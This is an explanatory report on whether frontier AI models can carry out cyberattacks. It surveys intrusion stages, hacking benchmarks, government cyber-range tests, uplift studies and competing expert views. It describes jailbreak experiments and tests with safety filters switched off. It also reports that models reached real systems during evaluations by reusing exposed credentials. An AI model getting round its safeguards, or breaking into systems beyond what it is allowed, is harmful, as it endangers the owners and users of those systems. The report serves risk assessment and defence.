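# Can frontier AI models hack banks, online accounts and government systems? The claims and the evidence

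## What it takes to break into a bank, an account or a government system

Hacking is getting into a computer system, or taking control of it, without its owner's permission. People do it for profit, espionage, protest or amusement. Much of it is patient technical work: researching a target, looking for a weakness, writing or borrowing a program to exploit it, and trying something else when that fails.

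Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can now do a good part of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes AI models doing better in hacking tests and competitions, and evidence that attackers have used AI in real operations. Whether a model could rob a bank, take over someone's email or get into a tax office's records is a narrower question that depends on what each job involves.

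### The stages of an intrusion

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, divides most attacks into four stages in its guide for businesses, *Common cyber attacks* (2016): survey, delivery, breach and affect. These stages apply to almost any target.

During the survey stage, an attacker who wants money from a mid-sized bank studies it from outside. Staff profiles on social networks show who works in the accounts department, and the bank's internet-facing systems may reveal what software they run.

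Delivery means getting within reach of a weakness. The attacker might email a malicious attachment to someone in the bank's accounts department, or directly attack an online service that the bank has failed to update. In the first case, the breach happens when the employee opens the attachment and the attacker's program starts running on that one office laptop, with the employee's permissions.

A single laptop seldom holds what the attacker came for, so much work remains in the final stage. The attacker looks for wider permissions (privilege escalation), ideally an administrator's account, which the NCSC describes as "an attacker's Holy Grail". With an administrator's powers, the attacker can map the network and move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they reach the customer records or the workstation from which staff release payments. They must do all this without setting off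 the bank's monitoring. The attacker then copies the records, wipes or locks the computers, or enters a payment to an account they control.

Any of these steps can fail, and the chances of failure compound. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of success at each, the whole intrusion succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. A model that is good at single steps may therefore still be poor at complete intrusions. Attackers can retry, but each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

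### How the three targets differ

At the imaginary bank, a thief who controls the payment workstation must still get past other controls to steal money. A large transfer may need a second employee's approval, fraud software may hold an unusual payment, and the receiving bank may freeze the funds. These controls depend on people and procedures as much as on code, so even a thief with a model that excels at finding software flaws could fail to get the payment through. An attacker who wants to steal customer data, or to extort the bank by locking its computers, does not need to defeat the payment controls.

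Breaking into an online account usually takes a step or two, rather than the long chain of steps in the bank intrusion. The company behind an email or shopping service may have excellent security, but attackers usually bypass it by targeting the account's owner or the owner's password. Exploiting an easily guessed password takes very little technical capability, as the NCSC pointed out, and even careful users can fall for a message that asks them to log in to a fake page. AI's contribution here may have little to do with software flaws. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives more convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) as its example of what a low-skilled attacker gets from AI.

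"Government system" covers anything from a town's parking-permit website to a classified military network, and we can infer little about one from a break-in at the other. Public bodies often run old software that they cannot easily replace because essential services depend on it. Cheap, ageing technology is a problem outside government too, and in November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations open to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. Public bodies also have to keep portals open to every citizen, and attackers can start from any web application that the public can reach. Attackers who break into governments often want information or disruption, so they can succeed by copying a database or shutting down a service, without having to get past anything like a bank's payment checks.

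### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the equipment around a model

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It need not be a programming mistake. NIST, the US standards institute, includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, and the NCSC includes misused features and user error as well as software flaws. The NCSC's example of a misused feature is the macro, a small program inside a Microsoft Office document, which criminals have exploited since the late 1990s.

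An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit for it are separate tasks, so a model may be able to do one but not the other.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists, but some definitions are looser. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires only that the weakness be "previously unknown". *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a group that coordinates the handling of software flaws, includes a sense in which the maker may already know of the flaw but has no fix ready when it becomes public. Anyone counting the zero-days a model has found needs to choose a definition.

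Zero-days are expensive. In 2016 the NCSC reported prices of hundreds of thousands of pounds. Attackers often use publicly known vulnerabilities instead. Once a vulnerability becomes public, reusable exploits follow, sometimes within days, and they keep working on any machine whose owner has not installed the fix. The NCSC observed that even skilled attackers frequently try these off-the-shelf tools first.

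A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole system, including the tools, as the thing to assess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly built better harnesses for some models and got stronger hacking performance from them than pre-release tests had shown.

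What a model can do also depends on its token budget, the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that it may read and write in one attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied larger budgets with the security firm Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt under the larger limit cost around $10 on average, which a petty criminal could easily afford. A report that a model cannot do something therefore means little unless it states the budget.

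Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor users and ban those who misuse it. Most of these measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. As AISI explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it where no developer can monitor its use. Refusal training is often easy to undo on such a model.

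### Capability, uplift, deployed behaviour and harm

A headline announcing that AI "can hack" a company may rest on any of four findings, and they support very different conclusions.

One is about capability, meaning what a model can do towards breaking into computer systems, given stated tools, time and help. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The network's designers had not deliberately planted a way in. This is strong evidence of capability.

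AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and cautioned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Finding out what the models do for the public requires a separate test with the safeguards on. That test must also allow for repeated attempts, since a user who is refused can rephrase the request and ask again.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools available without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of uplift that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use leading models of 2025. For complete attack chains, the benefit was generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion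 rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of those with AI access ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of that group needed three or more follow-up requests, which slowed them down.

That result was soon out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for letting a model work on a computer by itself, had solved the same challenges with two newer models. It took under an hour for each challenge and cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The test measured capability rather than uplift, because it did not compare people working with and without the agent. But it is highly relevant to uplift,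 because a novice who can install the agent no longer needs the skills that the earlier participants lacked. Both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

How much a model helps an attacker also depends on the attacker. Murray and colleagues divide this uplift into a better chance of success per attack (efficacy uplift), more attacks (volume uplift) and access to larger or better-defended victims (target uplift). An expert team might learn nothing from a model and still use it to attack ten times as many organisations.

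Finally, harm is what victims suffer, such as stolen money, exposed records, or a hospital or tax office that cannot work. Jackson and colleagues call model capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". An attacker has to use a capability against a target before it causes harm.

### What turns capability into harm

Murray and colleagues break the risk from a given type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the simplest case, the expected yearly damage is the product of the four. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success and £50,000 of damage per success, the expected result is 10 successful attacks and £500,000 of damage. If AI doubles both the attempts and the chance of success, the total rises to £2 million, even though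 the damage from each success stays the same.

Those figures are invented, and good real ones are scarce. Murray and colleagues relied on estimates from experts and from language models standing in for experts. In seven of nine attack scenarios, they estimated higher risk with late-2025 AI than without AI, and no single factor accounted for the rise. They advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The breakdown is more useful than the totals because it shows what a claim about capability covers and what it leaves out.

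The number of attackers a model could help depends partly on who can use it. A model open only to vetted users doesn't help criminals who can't get access, but the restriction may not protect anyone for long. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model when AISI ran its tests in mid-2026, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

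Motive also matters, because many people who could break into a system don't want to, and a model does not obviously change that. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged AI unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

How well the targets are defended also matters. Many attackers scan the internet indiscriminately instead of choosing a victim, and attack whatever vulnerable systems they find. The NCSC advises every connected organisation to expect this. A mediocre model used against thousands of neglected systems could do more damage than an excellent one aimed at a single well-defended bank.

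### Where the evidence comes from

Claims about AI hacking draw on four kinds of evidence. The most common kind is scores on test tasks. These are often self-contained puzzles, known as capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver retrieves a hidden string of text. Other tasks use real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of Easy challenges in one such test suite, 30 per cent of Medium, 39 per cent of Hard and none of the Elite ones. Jackson and colleagues consider such scores most useful for showing that a capability exists, and poor measures of how likely or damaging its use would be.

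Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, come closer to a real intrusion because the model has to link many steps. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. When AISI described its ranges in mid-2026, they had no active defenders trying to remove the intruder.

AI developers also publish evidence from monitoring the models they run, which sometimes lets them catch attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a growing number of these disclosures, some involving groups linked to states. Outsiders usually see only what the company decides to publish.

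Records of real incidents are the evidence closest to actual harm, but they have large gaps. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43 per cent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, but that includes only incidents that organisations had noticed and were willing to report. Establishing AI's role is even harder. Jackson and colleagues say that public vulnerability trackers typically do not record whether AI contributed, even where other sources confirm that it did. They also expect it to become harder to compare attacks with and without AI as criminals come to use it routinely, because fewer attacks will be known to have happened without it.

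## Three views of frontier models as attackers

OpenAI and AISI conclude from the tests of 2026 that frontier models can already carry out attacks that used to need a team of experts. Sceptics such as the writer Cal Newport reply that companies claim more than outsiders can check. For most of the year the NCSC held a third view, that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper but known defences still determine whether they succeed.

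### Attacks that used to need expert teams

Expert teams can do what ordinary criminals cannot: find unreported flaws, turn them into working exploits, and link several steps into a route through a well-defended network. OpenAI and AISI report that models have now done all of this without anyone guiding the individual steps. A model also costs far less than a team, and anyone with access can run as many copies as they can pay for. If that is right, a shortage of skilled people no longer limits serious attacks much, and organisations should prepare before the attacks begin.

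On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra met the threshold. The rating means that a model can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real systems, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's main evidence was that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and had built working exploits from them. Irregular also measured a rise in average success on one of its test suites, from 27 per cent with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 59 per cent with Astra.

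AISI bases its case as much on how the Astra models got through its Zero Energy network as on their success. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months preparing the network and "expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin.

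The argument rests partly on how quickly models are improving. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company in April 2026. By November, two models got through a hardened network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, failed every time. AISI also expects models to do better with a better harness, a bigger budget or a human helper.

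The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, gave a more urgent warning but made weaker claims. In a joint statement to business leaders on 22 June, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) asked company boards to act on a forecast that frontier models would exceed what industry anticipated and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also said that AI was already lowering barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. But they published no test results or incident counts with the warning, and they did not claim that models could already replace expert teams.

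A September 2026 paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also supports this view.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport concludes that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone independent has verified it. Newport argues that a company that describes its model as dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers how powerful the model is, and that nobody else can test the description if the company keeps the model private. When outsiders examine the published examples, Newport adds, they often find them less impressive than the announcement.

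Newport argued in April 2026 that Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws was not new. Anthropic had just announced the model and withheld it from the public because of that skill. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of the known vulnerabilities they gave it, and Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 zero-days. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, and Newport saw this as steady progress.

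He also cited Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. Fort had shown that eight cheap models could all spot a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE gave those models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, and called the result an upper bound on what they would manage alone, as a reader pointed out beneath Newport's article.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) raise a separate objection in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They argue that a test result depends on the model, its harness and the scoring rule together, so anyone who attributes it to the model alone has misidentified the source of the danger.

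To demonstrate this, Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. The pipeline searched code for suspicious patterns, drew on a handmade collection of exploits, and ran the software to see whether it really failed. The full pipeline found all nine weaknesses planted in a test program. Without the handmade parts, the same model caused no confirmed crashes and pointed to the right line of code for only two of the nine. The paper also cites AgentFlow, a project on improving harnesses automatically. With the same model, pass rates on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across publicly ranked harnesses.

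Their other experiment concerns the scoring rule. They had five copies of a small model write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, and send 225 each to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The prompts were designed to elicit instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with hacking. An AI judge scored 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance. For GPT-4o the two success rates were much closer, 60.9 per cent according to the judge and 45.8 per cent according to the human reading.

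That human reading is a weak point because only one person did it and kept no record of the individual decisions. Two automated graders using a published rubric put Claude Sonnet 4 at about 5 and 12 per cent, still far below GPT-4o. The experiment measured what chatbots wrote, and newer models had replaced both of these by mid-2026. It is evidence that a jailbreak score can exaggerate harm, but it does not show whether the results of simulated intrusions do too.

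Riegler and colleagues think confusion about measurement has already affected policy. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the government was reacting to a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure what the jailbreak added. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards.

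Newport's April article and the latest version of the Riegler paper, which covers events up to August, both predate AISI's tests of the Astra models. Fort has since argued that AISLE's system matches and sometimes beats Mythos, an earlier model, at finding unknown flaws. The autumn results meet part of Newport's demand, because a government institute ran the tests. The point about harnesses applies equally to AISI's tests, but the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same network suggests that better models made much of the difference.

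### Familiar attacks, faster and cheaper

The NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, often with cheap open models. It wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An agent may find an old weakness sooner than a person would, but it cannot use one that the owner has already fixed, so the outcome still depends on how good an organisation's ordinary security is. The agency said that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

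On this account, AI mainly gives attackers speed and persistence. The agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run, so they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. This is close to what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, meaning more attacks but not necessarily cleverer ones. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

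The agency was still concerned. Earlier that month, NCSC leaders had predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Attacks that exploit old flaws can still cause harm, such as the loss of a hospital's records.

### How the NCSC's tone changed

A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh, on the same day that AISI announced the Zero Energy results. The post called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report on the post. The agency now thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of recognised security standards. It considered risk analyses from 2025 or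 earlier probably out of date. It expected open models to reach comparable ability during 2027 and urged organisations to patch their internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

In November the NCSC was describing criminals with cheap tools, while its December post was about some of the most capable models in existence, running in a laboratory with their safeguards off, so the two statements are consistent. According to KBY Technologies, the agency also wrote in December that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. Most of its advice was unchanged.

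However, one step in the November argument became weaker. The agency had pointed to past incidents to show that good practice works. Zero Energy followed many good practices, and the NCSC had helped review its security design, but the models still got in. This was easier because a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, and no security team was there to respond. Even so, defences that stop nearly all the attacks criminals try in 2026 may not stop the attacks they can try once comparable models are freely available.

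### Where the views are compatible

Horne signed the Five Eyes warning in June and was still telling organisations in November that AI had not invented new ways to attack them. The two positions are consistent. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies followed their forecast with familiar precautions: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing fixes faster, dealing with unsupported software, controlling who has access, and rehearsing for a breach. They wrote that these measures "are not new, but are now urgent". Someone can believe that models are approaching or matching expert teams and still think that most organisations should start with the basics, if only because most attackers look for easy targets.

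The sceptics also see reasons for concern. Newport accepted that language models had created significant security problems, and denied only that Mythos had been shown to change the situation much. Riegler and colleagues consider limits on access to powerful models necessary, though not sufficient. Their argument can even make the danger look larger, because if a good harness can turn a modest model into a capable attacker, withholding the best models protects people less than it seems to. In the AgentFlow work, an open-weight model with a well-tuned harness found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. The work took a cluster of 192 specialised processors running for a week, which a petty criminal would be unlikely to have.

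Much of the apparent conflict between AISI and the NCSC's November post comes from differences in model access. AISI measured what the best models can do for a tester with privileged access, while the NCSC described what ordinary attackers do with the models they can get. Both accounts can be accurate, but the gap between what testers and ordinary attackers can do will narrow if open models continue to trail the best models by only a few months.

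The views do conflict in their stronger forms. If a model can reliably defeat a well-run network by itself, ordinary good security practice will not always be enough to stop an attack. And if harnesses and human operators account for most of the success, OpenAI's rating mostly reflects their contribution rather than Astra's own ability.

### The questions that divide them

People disagree first about what a test score measures. Newport warns that benchmarks are narrow and that developers can tune their models to pass them. His own example, the 16-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, can support either side, because it looks modest but also means that the share of failed tasks fell by half. Developers have doubts too. After Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploit-writing, OpenAI was concerned that the model might already have seen the material in training, so it built a replacement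 test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Riegler and colleagues argue that a cleaner test would not settle the matter, because the score would still measure the model and the harness together.

Another disagreement is over whether a simulated break-in predicts a real one. Zorz notes that Zero Energy, unlike most companies' networks, was small, had no cloud services or real users, and had nobody responding to alarms. Some of these differences probably made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, since a real company usually has old, neglected equipment that an intruder can exploit. AISI takes the result as a sign of what models can now do. A sceptic could accept that and still expect a competent security team to remove the model from a real network.

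The account of what Astra did against a browser and an operating system comes from OpenAI itself. AISI supplied independent evidence, and Constantin reports that the institute considered its results consistent with the Critical rating. But AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, and few other outsiders could arrange that. Newport's standard of independent verification does not specify whether one government institute is enough or whether other researchers must be able to repeat the work.

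When the NCSC reports that criminals used AI agents in real attacks, it is again unclear how much credit belongs to the model, the harness, or the person who chose the victim and started the attack. Accidents during testing are just as hard to interpret. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. People who fear autonomous attackers can cite these accidents because the models got into real systems, while people who trust ordinary defences can cite them because most of the methods were basic.

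The same models can also help defenders find flaws to fix, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. OpenAI wants defenders to use them first, and the Five Eyes agencies expect AI to improve defence over time. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official who also helped write the November post, argued in September that attackers have the advantage for now. He wrote that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas a defender's may get no such signal and can break the system it is protecting. The evidence at that point did not clearly favour either side. Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, and no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared, though the NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

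## What a score on a hacking test measures

A score on a hacking test depends on how much of the work the testers did beforehand and what they counted as success. In one test, the model gets faulty code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. In another, it gets access to a phone and is told to read someone's contacts. Reports call both "exploiting real vulnerabilities". Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says that testers began with multiple-choice questions, moved on to puzzles from hacking competitions, and now use more complex tests of particular attack skills.

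### Knowledge questions and hacking puzzles

The simplest tests are written exams. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) classes them as static benchmarks, because the model answers questions about security without operating a computer. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on which four open-weight models answered between 61.4 and 70.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Meta then had the same models attack ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. Meta told the models what kinds of vulnerability to expect, and when one failed a step, Meta gave it the answer and let it continue. None of the models fully compromised any of the machines, even with ten attempts at each.

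Exam scores were also a poor predictor of how well the four models could hack. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the exam but solved the fewest of 40 hacking puzzles, seven, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest and solved the most, 11. All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and four is too few to establish a pattern. But the result is a good reason not to worry much about a model just because it knows a lot about hacking.

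Those puzzles came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks taken from four competitions. The model attacks deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string, or flag, which makes success easy to check. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. The first human team to solve each one took anywhere from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Because every puzzle contains a solvable flaw, the tasks leave out the uncertainty an attacker faces with a real system, where there may be nothing to find.

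According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI's own suite has 70 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. AISI cautioned that even expert tasks test specific skills in isolation.

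### Crashing a program and taking control of it

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects. In the version that companies usually report, the model receives a description of a flaw that has already been reported and fixed, and must write an input that crashes the unfixed program. The best single model scored 17.9 per cent when the benchmark came out, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 per cent, the figure Newport cited, and several companies have since claimed more than 90 per cent. The benchmark has a harder level, but few companies publish results for it.

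A crash is usually only the first step in an attack, because the attacker wants the program to run their commands. CVE-Bench comes closer to testing this, with 40 tasks in which the model has to exploit published flaws in web applications. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 12.5 per cent as the best result in February, before more capable models appeared that spring.

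*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get from crashing a program to fully controlling it. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It then tries to work through 16 steps, in five groups, that end with running code of its own choosing. V8's normal defences stay on. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The score combines the best results from three runs.

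The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in the main test by Lee and Brumley.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8 | Got past V8's sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

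Mythos Preview would look about a third better than GPT-5.5 on a test that stopped at triggering the flaw, but it won by 18 to nothing on running its own code. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise says that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum, and that the gap in exploit-writing became obvious only with newer tests such as ExploitBench. This counts against Newport's argument that Mythos Preview was just another step in steady progress, since he relied partly on its CyberGym score. However, ExploitBench doesn't test the search for a flaw, and it covers only one component of a browser, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections.

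*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the fix. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (about 17 per cent) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13 per cent). The highest achievable score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

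The researchers had switched off the standard defences for those runs. When they turned the defences back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. So the headline figures are for software with some of its usual protections removed, and those protections stopped most, but not all, of the exploits.

The researchers had also arranged for the developers' safety filters to be off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. The researchers did not test whether users could get around the filters by rephrasing refused requests.

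Scores have risen since. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that in June 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym. That is more than double Mythos Preview's result, but the comparison is fair only if the time limits and defences were the same. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed its Claude Opus 5 model on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

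### Attacks on current products

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* comes closest to what a skilled attacker does before choosing a victim. The model attacks a real product, such as a phone, a router, a database or a service that processes uploaded files. Irregular sets the starting position, the tools and the objective, which might be to read a phone's messages or to run code on a server. It plants no flaws and does not say where to look. The model proves success by producing a hidden value that it can obtain only by achieving the objective. Most challenges in the other benchmarks begin after someone has found the flaw, but here the model usually has to find one too. Some challenges use older software versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately.

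When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 per cent, on the same version of the benchmark. Astra also found several zero-days. One, in a widely used database, could allow an attacker with network access to the server to run commands on it. Another allowed an app with permission to read text messages to alter or delete them as well. Astra also broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have taken over a normally configured browser.

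Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty band, Elite. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model runs, based on factors such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how many steps an attack is likely to need. The bands predicted to be harder were not always harder for the models. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate barely changed across Easy, Medium and Hard, at 14, 15 and 17 per cent. The zero for Elite therefore does not establish a clear ceiling, but it is still informative, particularly as Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

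FrontierCyber mostly does not test whether a model can attack without the victim noticing. Irregular lists detection pressure, which would require the model to avoid setting off alarms, among the features it could add later. Avoiding detection matters a great deal to someone attacking a bank, though not to someone attacking a phone they bought themselves.

### When the answers may already be public

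When a benchmark is built from known flaws, the answers may be in the model's training data, a problem testers call contamination. ExploitBench is particularly exposed to it. Its flaws are public, and Google gives people a reason to write solutions by offering $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each flaw. Lee and Brumley also put their code online, along with complete records of the publicly available models' attempts.

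After Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a replacement test because it was concerned about contamination. The new test used 20 serious flaws in V8, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did on this test, and it used far fewer tokens. In one exploit chain, it also used two zero-days it had discovered during the test. Nobody had published a solution involving those flaws, so Astra cannot simply have remembered one.

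This makes recall an unlikely explanation for Astra's lead, but the perfect score still doesn't measure what happens outside the test. The new set is small, with each flaw worth five percentage points, and it still starts from known flaws in a single piece of software. It will also become less useful as people write about the flaws. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same dated snapshot of its benchmark and at the same time, since results from June and September may differ only because a flaw became public in between.

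Contamination is often partial. A model that has read about a flaw may still have to rebuild the vulnerable program, adapt an old exploit and get it working in an unfamiliar set-up. Attackers who use published flaws do this too, so a contaminated score can be useful evidence about that kind of attack. It is much weaker evidence that a model can discover new flaws.

### Budgets and harnesses

A model usually scores higher when it can use more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that on simulated networks, each tenfold increase in computing effort added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed.

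The budget for a test can also change the gap between two models' scores. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks within half an hour and then made almost no further progress, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after the second hour. A short time limit therefore hides more of what the stronger model can do. The longest runs available are more relevant to what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and low-budget runs are more relevant to the threat from petty criminals.

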